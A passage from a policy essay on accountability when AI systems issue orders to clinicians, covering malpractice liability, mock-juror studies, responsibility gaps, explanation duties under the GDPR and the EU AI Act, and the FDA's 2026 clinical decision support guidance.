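| Wrong order, followed | Blame, and perhaps a negligence claim if the danger was obvious | Liability for the protocol and for any negligence of hers | Liability if a defect in the software caused the order |
| Wrong order, refused | Possible discipline for breaking the protocol | No claim, because nobody suffered an injury | No claim, for the same reason |

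An employer generally has to pay for its staff's negligence at work, so the nurse is unlikely to pay the damages. She can still lose her job or her licence. Obeying the protocol would not fully protect her, because courts expect nurses to question an order that any competent nurse would recognise as dangerous. A court might forgive her for giving the fluid, since swollen ankles have many causes, but it would less readily forgive a nurse who had seen a dialysis catheter, as Adam Hart did.

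If a clinician refuses a wrong order from an AI system, people outside the ward may never learn of it. The patient has no injury to sue over, but the clinician may still have to explain why she broke the protocol.

She also has to choose before she knows the outcome. Suppose that refusing a right order would bring her three times as much blame and discipline as following a wrong one. If she wanted only to protect herself, she would refuse when she was more than 75 percent sure that the order was wrong. But if the two mistakes were equally bad for the patient, it would be better for him if she refused whenever she was more than 50 percent sure. A nurse who was 60 percent sure that the order was wrong would therefore protect herself by giving fluid that she thought would probably harm him.

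### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with an AI

Experiments with mock jurors suggest the law may well push in this direction. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues gave American adults two malpractice cases against a radiologist, who had missed a brain bleed in one and a chest abnormality in the other. Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, describes the brain bleed results, and AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, gives some of the exact figures and reports 1,334 participants.

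| What jurors learned about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | about 56% |
| It missed the bleed too | 50% |
| It found the bleed | 73% |
| It missed the bleed too, and they learned how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| It found the bleed, and they learned that half of its alarms are false | 49% |

A radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI also missed resembles someone who followed a wrong instruction. One who missed a bleed that the AI found resembles someone who refused a correct instruction. Jurors judged the second radiologist much more harshly, although both patients suffered the same harm. In the chest case, 64 percent judged against the radiologist who agreed with the AI, and 79 percent against the one who disagreed. Bernstein suspects that people expect AI to get everything right. Telling jurors about the AI's errors made them about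 a third more lenient in both situations, but they still judged disagreement with the AI more harshly.

The study did not cover a doctor who acts on a false alarm and gives a patient harmful treatment, so it provides little evidence about the nurse who follows the order and causes her patient's lungs to fill with fluid.

A further experiment by the same team varied how the radiologist worked. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a hypothetical patient. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) explains that the AI flagged a brain bleed, the radiologist missed it, and a clot-dissolving drug then made the bleeding worse. Some participants learned that the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result. Others learned that he had read it alone first and then again with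 the result. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75 percent found him at fault after one reading and 53 percent after two. He made the same mistake in both versions, but participants in the second could see that he had formed his own view. A nurse who examines her patient and writes down her findings before refusing an order might also be blamed less.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors, conducted in 2023 and 2024. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's default AI system before choosing a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. The AI recommended one of the two doses, and the doctor either followed the recommendation or gave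 the other dose. In every version, the patient was harmed. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

Among the Americans, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if she had overruled the AI to give it. A doctor who gave the nonstandard dose scored 5.16 with the AI's support and 4.74 without it. For either treatment, the AI's support raised her score by about 0.4 points. The German doctors were more lenient overall and rated accepting a nonstandard recommendation as no less reasonable than accepting a standard one.

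Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from following AI, as some legal scholars had feared it would. But the same results mean that the law may discourage doctors from refusing. The effect is modest, since every average rating was above the midpoint of the scale. The ratings may also differ from the verdicts of real jurors, who hear days of testimony and argue with each other. Still, even a modest effect can be enough for a hospital's lawyers to advise staff to follow the AI.

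### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers worry about a different problem, that nobody may deserve the blame at all. Andreas Matthias described it in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives. Under this principle, it is fairly clear who is responsible for an ordinary machine. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, so she accepts responsibility by using it as described. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. But neither can predict what a machine will do if it keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody could justly be held responsible for some of the harm they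 cause.

One of his examples was software that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its designers had made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this also led to more false alarms, which can cause patients great distress and expense. He argued that having an expert check every diagnosis would not solve the problem, because the software was meant for places that had no expert.

The gap is narrower on the nurse's ward. Her sepsis software may change only when the developer updates it, and identifiable people chose its threshold and wrote the protocol that turns an alert into an order for fluids. They could have found out that the order was dangerous for some patients. If they did not, that is ordinary carelessness, and they should answer for the harm.

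*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a harder case. A radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the AI before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The patient dies of the cancer. Deferring was the better choice given what he knew, and nobody can explain why the AI made this mistake.

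Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap even here. One reply is that no one did anything wrong if the AI had passed proper tests and the doctor met the accepted standard of care. Another is that whoever delegates a task to a machine remains responsible for the result. That would make the radiologist responsible, since he chose to defer. It also suggests that a nurse under orders is not responsible, because the hospital delegated the task and she had no say.

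### The moral crumple zone

People rarely leave blame unassigned and tend to give it to whoever was closest. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

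Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, when operators overrode an automatic system that was working correctly. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. Backup pumps started automatically, as designed. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, thought there was too much water and shut the pumps off. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error.

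Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse, but she argues that the coverage concentrated on them and left out people who had more control over the conditions the operators worked in. The designers had built a control room that hid information the operators needed. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe whose repair set off the accident, but kept the reactor running.

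People may assign blame this way even when they know the person had little control. In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), David Abbink, a professor at the university, describes simulation studies of automated driving in which participants held the driver responsible although they knew he could not reasonably have intervened. Some doctors also expect to be blamed. One doctor interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* said "It's still the psychiatrist's fault" if a psychiatrist trusts a machine's assessment of a patient who then dies by suicide.

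The accountability-authority asymmetry that Lee and colleagues found among bankers can lead to a crumple zone. The nurse would be in one if the hospital responded to a complaint about the fluid by pointing out that she had hung the bag.

### Sharing responsibility before anything goes wrong

Lang and colleagues propose that clinicians, hospitals, programmers and their companies each volunteer for part of the responsibility, including for harm that is not strictly their fault. Maximilian Kiener goes further and argues in *AI and Responsibility* that there is too much responsibility, not too little. He starts with a lorry driver who has done nothing wrong but, through bad luck, runs over a child. It would be callous of the driver to shrug it off, and the parents can demand that he explain what happened and acknowledge his part in it. Kiener holds that people must answer in this way for any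 harm that they caused and had an obligation to guard against.

Many people meet that condition when an AI contributes to an injury. The nurse, the managers who wrote the protocol and the engineers who built the software would all owe the patient's family an explanation. This view is attractive because families often want an explanation more than money, and because the nurse can answer for her part without accepting that she was to blame. It does not settle who should pay or lose their job. Kiener accepts that an abundance of responsible people is hard to deal with in practice, and each of them can still blame the others.

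Someone could instead accept responsibility in advance. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) suggests that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check" for whatever a military robot does. A hospital's chief medical officer could do the same for an AI that issues orders. This is fair only if the person who signs can also restrict the system or switch it off. If the hospital instead made its nurses sign as a condition of employment, it would formally make them the crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they have little control over.

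Dividing responsibility by what each party can control seems more practical. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a review from November 2026, would make developers accountable for design, testing and updates, and hospitals for buying the tool, checking it locally, training staff and designing the workflow. Clinicians would answer for using it within its intended purpose and with professional judgment. Their share should be limited because, as *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* explains, a clinician cannot inspect the training data, change an update or detect on her own that the system's performance has drifted. Under this division, the hospital would answer for an order to give fluids to every flagged patient, and the nurse would answer for how carefully she examined her patient.

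### The BMJ's case against the "clinician in the loop"

Regulators have mostly relied on the clinician. In *Clinician in the loop* (BMJ, May 2026), David Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve an AI's output before anyone acts on it. They argue that this moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who cannot reliably catch a complex system's errors while also caring for patients.

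In their example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees what she judges to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the result, the patient may go through unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the algorithm then turns out to be right, the patient suffers from the delay and the endocrinologist may be liable. The output is a directive in practice, even though nobody has ordered her to follow it, because overriding it brings her more work and legal risk than accepting it.

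Others make similar arguments about doctors' working conditions. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, imagine a clinic that buys an accurate AI, reduces its doctors to checking the output and gives them too many patients to check it properly. If a patient were then harmed, the doctors would be "liability sponges", absorbing claims that partly belong to the clinic that designed the workflow. Medical Protection (2025) shares Ben Green's doubts about relying on a person to catch the machine's errors. It indemnifies doctors and dentists, so it has a financial interest in the question.

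The EU's AI Act partly addresses this question. Omeljančiuk and colleagues explain that the Act makes the developer responsible for the system's safety as a product, and requires the deployer to assign oversight to someone with the competence, training and authority for it. But they think the Act leaves the clinician in the weakest position, accountable for overseeing a system that she did not design or choose and cannot independently verify.

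Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 87 compared people working with and without AI. Results were better with AI in 76 of the 87, so keeping doctors in the loop has some value. However, beating an unaided doctor does not show that a doctor can catch the AI's mistakes, and many of the studies took place in controlled settings. Strong and colleagues also found that researchers often discussed accountability but rarely tested it.

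*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), in BMJ Digital Health & AI, makes the problem raised by Toro-Tobon and colleagues more serious, though it is not a reply to them. It cites studies of complex medical reasoning in which AI alone did better than doctors who had access to the same AI. If that became normal in practice, a doctor's corrections would on average make decisions worse, and the main reason left for having her sign would be that someone has to answer for the result. That is a poor reason, because a hospital or company can answer for a machine without a doctor pretending to check it.

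### What an injured patient has to prove

In both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the defendant owed him a duty of care, breached it and so caused his injury. According to Tacconelli and colleagues, American juries usually decide whether there was a breach by choosing between experts hired by each side, while German judges rely heavily on an independent, court-appointed expert. Courts in both countries have moved from judging doctors by customary practice towards judging them by what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances.

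An AI's order can affect the standard of care but does not set it. If most hospitals adopt a sepsis tool, experts will find it easier to say that a competent nurse would have followed it. The hospital's own protocol can also be evidence of what the nurse should have done, though an American court would not normally treat it as conclusive. A hospital that makes the software's orders binding therefore gives the patient's lawyer an argument against any nurse who departs from them.

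Suing the developer is harder in the United States. Courts have not settled whether standalone software counts as a product under state liability law, and a company may argue that it warned the clinicians, who were supposed to use their judgment. Manufacturers also often disclaim liability, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, while the clinician can still be held liable.

In the EU, the developer's liability changes on 9 December 2026, when the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) begins to apply. It covers products that companies put on the market after that date, while a 1985 law still covers older ones. The new directive expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. The patient has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the law requires or people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused his injury. He does not have to prove that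 the developer was careless.

Several of its rules matter when a person carries out an AI's order. If the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. But it cannot reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that the nurse or the hospital was also at fault, and a disclaimer in its contract with the hospital does not affect the patient's claim. A hospital that develops its own software can count as the manufacturer.

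The patient on the ward may still have no claim under the directive. If the software correctly detected sepsis and the hospital's protocol turned every alert into an order for fluids, the software worked as it should have. He would then have to sue the hospital for negligence under national law.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made some negligence claims of this kind easier. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. Even that law might not have helped him, because its preamble said it did not need to cover harm that a person caused after considering an AI's information or advice. His lawyers would have had to argue that the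 nurse had received an order and had no real chance to weigh it.

### Comparing the remedies

Making developers liable puts pressure on the companies that can correct a fault for every hospital at once, but it does little about a bad protocol or an overworked ward. Making employers liable puts pressure on the people who control protocols and staffing. It also gives the patient someone who can afford to pay, whether the nurse wrongly followed an order or wrongly refused one. But a hospital worried about claims over refused orders may punish refusal more severely.

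Insurance compensates the patient but doesn't improve the software unless the insurer charges more for systems that nobody has tested properly. It is most useful when nobody was at fault. Matthias noted that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of such accidents, and New Zealand compensates people for injuries from medical treatment regardless of negligence. Insurance can also cover the AI itself, as in one American pilot of automated prescription renewals.

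None of these helps a nurse whose employer disciplines her for refusing an order that was wrong. She needs protection for refusals made in good faith. Texas has a version of this called safe harbor. A nurse who believes that an assignment would breach her duty to a patient can ask for a review by other nurses, and the law then protects her from employer retaliation and sanctions against her licence. It does not stop the patient from suing, and it should not, since her mistake may have harmed or killed him. The hospital can pay compensation for the harm without punishing her.

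Such protection could bring the nurse's interests closer to her patient's. If it reduced the penalty for refusing a right order to match the penalty for following a wrong one, she would need to be only 50 percent sure that an order was wrong before refusing it, rather than 75 percent. But if she faced no penalty for refusing, her safest course would be to refuse any order she doubted even slightly. The protection should therefore depend on her having examined the patient, recorded what she saw and called a doctor as soon as she could.

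## What must people be told about an AI's instructions?

A nurse can use a right to refuse only if she knows she has it and knows that the order came from software. Adam Hart heard his order from the charge nurse, who happened to cite the sepsis alert. If she had just told him to start fluids, he might have assumed that a colleague had examined the patient and judged fluids safe.

Nurses are one of four groups who need information about an AI's instructions.

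| Audience | What they need to know | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | That software issued the instruction, what it was based on, how often such instructions are right, and how to refuse | Follow, question or refuse this instruction |
| Affected person | That the deployer used AI, the main reasons for what happened, and how to contest it | Agree, object or appeal |
| Deployer's reviewers | Each instruction, the data and software version behind it, who followed or refused it and why, and what happened next | Find repeated mistakes and change the rule |
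| Outside auditors | The same records, plus test results, the written protocol and how managers treat people who refuse | Check whether the deployer's own account is true |

The person receiving an instruction may have only a minute to read, so she needs a few facts about one case. Reviewers need records of thousands of cases, because some faults show up only as patterns. If nurses reject the AI's instruction to give fluids for 30 of 40 dialysis patients but for hardly anyone else, the protocol probably needs an exception, and no single nurse could have discovered that.

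An auditor who wants to know whether a forecast works as an order needs to look beyond the software, starting with records of how managers evaluate and discipline staff, such as those UnitedHealth has to hand over in the Lokken case.

### A notice for one instruction

A single notice can serve both the nurse and the patient. This one is for an imaginary hospital, and its figures are invented.

Suppose a hospital's sepsis software instructs a nurse at 14:10 to take blood cultures from the patient in bed 12 by 14:40. The nurse must be told that the instruction came from software, that no doctor has reviewed it, and that the hospital's sepsis committee approved the rule behind it. The nurse must also be told the reasons for it, which are a fast heart rate (117), a temperature of 38.6°C and a high white cell count, and that the software would not have sent it if the white cell count had been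 normal. About 3 in 10 patients who trigger this alert have sepsis, and the alert is less reliable for people with leukaemia or having chemotherapy, so the nurse must be told this too. The nurse must know that they may refuse without asking permission, that if they do they should write down what they saw and call the duty doctor, and that the hospital will not discipline them for refusing in good faith. The patient must be told that software asked for the test after checking their records, that they can ask why, say no, or ask a doctor to decide, and that they can question it later by contacting the patient office and quoting S-2217.

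Melissa Beebe thought the algorithm had failed to allow for her patient's leukaemia. The line about the white cell count would have helped her see at once that the alert depended on a measurement that leukaemia itself changes.

The notice uses "3 in 10" because an overall accuracy figure would mislead the nurse. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the software flags 40 of them, along with 95 of the 950 who do not. It has classified 895 patients correctly, so the vendor can advertise it as about 90 percent accurate. But only 40 of the 135 patients it flagged have sepsis, which is about 30 percent. A nurse responding to an alert needs the second figure. She may still decide to take blood, since a test does little harm and could catch a dangerous infection.

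### Lazar's duty of explanation

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, thinks that people are owed explanations even when the AI is right. He starts from power, which he understands as the ability to shape other people's lives when they cannot do the same in return. In *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024), he says that when software merely applies rules somebody programmed, the people who put it in place hold the power. By that account, the hospital holds the power on the ward.

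*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* argues that good results are not enough to justify power. Those who hold power must also follow rules that people can know in advance, treat like cases alike and let people challenge the outcome, which Lazar calls procedural legitimacy. They must also have the right to hold that power, which Lazar calls proper authority.

He derives a publicity requirement from them, under which any reasonably competent member of a community should be able to find out whether those who govern it meet both standards. People can't hold the powerful to account if nobody can find this out. Secret or impenetrable software prevents people from finding out unless its operators explain what they are doing.

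Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random, tells only the people it picked and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some litter. He cannot show that anyone appointed him, and Lazar doubts that his order gives you any reason to obey. A nurse who reads "draw blood now" and cannot find out who approved the rule behind it is in a similar position, although she does know who employs her.

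This kind of explanation should identify the rule, the evidence behind it and the people who made the important choices, and trace them back to whoever authorised them. It should also show whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the result. It does not require the mathematics of the model. Lazar thinks the duty is owed mainly to the political community as a whole, so an organisation need not explain every decision as it makes it, but it must be able to when someone asks.

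One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that the same reasoning would excuse a wise dictator. He adds that medicine is unusual, because trials can show whether a treatment works.

His reply is less convincing for a sepsis alert than for a benefits office, since researchers can test the alert against what happens to patients. But a trial can show that an order helps most patients without showing who decided that nurses may not refuse it. The harder problem is that Lazar grounds the authority to govern in democratic authorisation, and nurses do not elect their managers. Still, he holds that his standards apply to some degree wherever the stakes are high and power is used to govern. An employer would therefore probably have to show that whoever made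 the rule had the legal and organisational authority to make it, and that staff can challenge it.

Explanations meant to improve accuracy have a different purpose, and they succeed if people accept more of the right instructions and fewer of the wrong ones. The notice's line about the sepsis committee gives the nurse no evidence about whether this patient has sepsis, but Lazar would want it there. The line about the white cell count serves both purposes.

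### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Explanations help less than one might expect. In a 2023 JAMA experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 American hospital clinicians made diagnoses from written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. On their own, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if it also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction.

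The researchers also showed them models they had deliberately biased. These reduced accuracy by 11.3 points without an explanation and by 9.1 points with one, a difference small enough to be chance. At best, the explanations recovered about a fifth of the lost accuracy.

Other experiments found that explanations could make people worse at catching an AI's mistakes. Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The same year, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Those who could see how the model worked were less able to correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

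In experiments with 731 people working on mazes, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations did reduce misplaced reliance on the AI when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. Ease of checking may account for some of the disagreement. Anyone can check a marked path through a maze by following it, but a clinician shown a highlighted patch on an X-ray still has to work out whether the patch matters.

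If that is right, a hospital should choose reasons that a nurse can check at the bedside, such as "high white cell count" or a warning about leukaemia, rather than a list of 40 variables with their weights. More detail can also lead overseers to reject more correct work, as it did with the AI overseers in *Beyond Accuracy*.

None of these experiments penalised people for rejecting the AI. They measured whether people changed their minds, but a nurse may be certain that a directive is wrong and still carry it out. A plausible explanation could make refusal harder, because her manager can later ask why she ignored the reasons on the screen. The experiments also did not use assistants that defend their instructions in fluent conversation, which may be more persuasive than a highlighted X-ray. The case for telling recipients how to refuse therefore does not depend on explanations improving their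 judgment.

### What European data protection law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that uses someone's personal data must tell them if it makes fully automated decisions with significant effects, which Article 22 restricts. It must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the decisions' significance and expected consequences. These duties apply when the organisation collects the data from the person (Article 13), gets it elsewhere (Article 14), or receives the person's request for access (Article 15).

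The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) decided what that phrase means. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. When she asked why, the agency told her little more than that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

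An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had broken the law, but Vienna's city council declined to enforce the ruling. CK challenged the council's decision in another court. That court appointed an expert, who said CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges that produced those values. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated in the same way over a year, so that CK could check whether its account was true.

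The Court of Justice took a different approach in February 2025, when it held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the agency could not use complexity as an excuse for explaining nothing. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The sample notice does this when it says that a normal white cell count would have produced no alert.

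The Court tied the explanation to Article 22's rights to express a view and contest the decision. People cannot use these rights properly if they do not understand the reasons for the decision. The explanation's purpose here is closer to Lazar's than to accuracy, although the Court gives the right to the individual, while Lazar's duty is mainly to the public.

The Court held that a company cannot refuse access just by calling its method a trade secret, and that Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This is a sensible way to check a company's honesty, but it is slow. In CK's case, which concerned a phone contract, more than five years passed between the ruling in her favour and the judgment explaining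 what she was entitled to.

### When a nurse's obedience makes the decision automated

A hospital might argue that Article 22 does not apply to a sepsis alert because a nurse, not the software, acts on it. That argument is good if the nurse can really refuse to follow the alert, but weaker if she cannot, because the Court held in SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be the decision when a lender draws strongly on it. By the same logic, the more strictly a hospital requires nurses to follow the alerts, the stronger a patient's claim to an explanation.

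The hospital could then face a more serious problem than writing explanations, because Article 22 forbids automated decisions based on health data unless the patient explicitly consents or a law permits them for reasons of substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards. An unconscious patient cannot consent, so the hospital would need such a law. Both judgments concerned credit, and a court might treat urgent care differently, or find that a blood test does not affect someone significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. Still, a European hospital has a good legal reason to make sure its nurses can refuse the system's instructions in practice.

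### Which AI Act duties apply now

The EU's AI Act was due to add more specific duties on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed many of them. Its preamble attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

The postponed rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including many in employment and public services, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

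| Article | Main duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Developers and deployers support their staff's understanding of AI | Applies, in a weaker form than before |
| 13 | Developers tell deployers how accurate a high-risk system is and where it fails | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| 14 | Developers design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand, disregard and stop them | Postponed to the same dates |
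| 26 | Deployers appoint competent overseers, keep logs and inform workers; for Annex III systems, they also inform people subject to decisions | Postponed to the same dates |
| 50 | Developers make sure people know they are dealing with an AI; other rules cover synthetic content | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | Deployers explain certain decisions to the people affected | In force since 2 August 2026, but probably with little effect yet |

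Article 50 contains the main new duty already in force, but it does little for someone who is given orders. A chatbot that tells a patient to take a pill must make clear that it is an AI, unless that is obvious, but it does not have to give its reasons. The duty also covers only systems that interact directly with people, so it would probably not have helped Hart, who got his instruction from a colleague. For employers using AI, *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* (Angene, 2026) highlights the labelling of deepfakes and some published text, which has little to do with instructions to staff.

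Article 86 is closer to what an affected person needs. As quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, it requires the deployer to explain "the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions that a person takes on the basis of the AI's output, so a deployer cannot avoid it by having someone sign off on the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the right to have limited practical effect, partly because it covers only high-risk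 systems and overlaps with the GDPR.

The Omnibus did not change Article 86, but it postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Under the Omnibus, the Act applies to "operators" of high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if the design later changes significantly. Deployers are operators under the Act. Read literally, this suspends Article 86 for every high-risk system now in use, possibly indefinitely for some. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A court might decide that the legislators did not mean to suspend a right they had left unchanged, but people cannot rely on that for now.

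Even then, many patients would fall outside Article 86, because it covers only systems in Annex III. That list includes emergency triage but not medical diagnosis in general.

Outside auditors can also get less information than the Act's text suggests. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents about a system through their country's market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. But developers and deployers will create many of those documents only when the postponed duties begin. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that, when the Omnibus passed, only a limited number of member states had told the Commission which authority would be their point of contact.

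The recipient does worst of all. The GDPR protects the person whose data the software used, and Article 86 protects the person subject to the decision. When a sepsis alert orders a nurse to draw blood, both of those people are the patient. Article 14 will eventually support whoever oversees the system, but a hospital can give that role to a manager who never sets foot on the ward. (Platform workers, such as delivery riders, have separate rights to information about the systems that manage them.)

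Article 4 does apply to the nurse today, and her employer must take measures to support her understanding of AI. The original text required measures to ensure, as far as possible, "a sufficient level" of understanding. The Omnibus removed those words and added that employers need not guarantee any particular level. She or her union would therefore mostly have to negotiate for the half of the sample notice addressed to her, which includes the failure rate and a promise not to punish her.

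## How have hospitals and regulators handled AI that tells clinicians what to do?

American law also separates advice from directives, but it uses the distinction to decide which software counts as a medical device. A device's developer often needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. Clinical decision support is software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted such software from device regulation if it meets all four of these criteria, which the law firm Covington sets out:

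1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic test devices or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

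The FDA holds that software giving a "specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive" fails the third criterion because, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, such software does more than support or make recommendations to a professional.

The FDA defines a directive by the software's output and its developer's intended use, without considering what happens to a nurse who refuses to follow it. A tool that lists three treatments could meet the third criterion even when a nurse's manager expects her to choose the top one, while a tool that displays "draw blood now" would fail in a hospital where nurses freely ignore the message.

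### The 2022 guidance and the 2026 revision

The FDA issued guidance in 2022 on how it interprets the four criteria, then replaced it on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment. The new guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), leaves the criteria as Congress wrote them but changes which software the agency will take enforcement action against.

| Issue | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
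|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails the third criterion, so the software has to offer options | Still fails, but the FDA will not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| A risk score for a specific disease | Fails the third criterion | The FDA has dropped this statement and will not enforce device rules for some scores |
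| Urgent decisions | Fail the third criterion | Mainly a problem under the fourth criterion, and still grounds for regulation |
| Automation bias | A reason for reading the third criterion narrowly | A reason to doubt that the clinician can review the output independently |
| Explaining the output | Detailed disclosure | A summary suited to the user, with the most relevant information first |

The FDA calls its new policy on software that gives a single recommendation "enforcement discretion", meaning it still regards the software as a device but chooses not to apply the rules. Lawyers differ in how they describe the policy. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* treats such software as potentially exempt, while Covington says the FDA has not changed its view of the law, as do Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The guidance's wording supports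 the latter view. The difference matters to developers because the FDA can withdraw its discretion without going back to Congress.

Moving urgency and automation bias to the fourth criterion makes little practical difference, but it is more logical, because a nurse who has to act within a minute cannot check the reasons for an instruction, no matter how many options the screen shows.

This table applies the guidance to three tools. The first two are the FDA's own examples, and the third applies the same reasoning to a sepsis alert like those in earlier cases.

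| Tool | Likely treatment | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends one approved drug for a doctor to consider, based on symptoms and medical history | The FDA does not enforce device rules | Only one option is appropriate, and the doctor can review the basis for it |
| Estimates the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The FDA does not enforce device rules | The inputs are well established, and the doctor has time to consider the score |
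| Flags sepsis and tells a nurse to start fluids immediately | The FDA regulates it as a device | It issues a directive and leaves little time for review |

Small changes can bring the heart tool back under regulation. Gonzalez and Newberger report that the FDA would require review if the tool predicted a heart problem within the next 24 hours or used genetic variants whose relevance had not been established. The FDA has not explained how far in the future a predicted problem must be for a tool to avoid review.

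If the sepsis tool were regulated, its developer could still seek authorisation, and a hospital could then buy it and write any protocol it chose. The exemption covers only software for health professionals, so a chatbot that tells patients what to do does not qualify.

### Was the FDA right to relax its rules?

Under the old policy on single recommendations, a developer who wanted the exemption seemed to have to list worse drugs as well, even if only one was suitable. Covington notes that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the FDA had imposed conditions that Congress never wrote. Gonzalez and Newberger add that developers found the 2022 disclosure requirements almost impossible to meet, especially if they wanted to protect proprietary methods.

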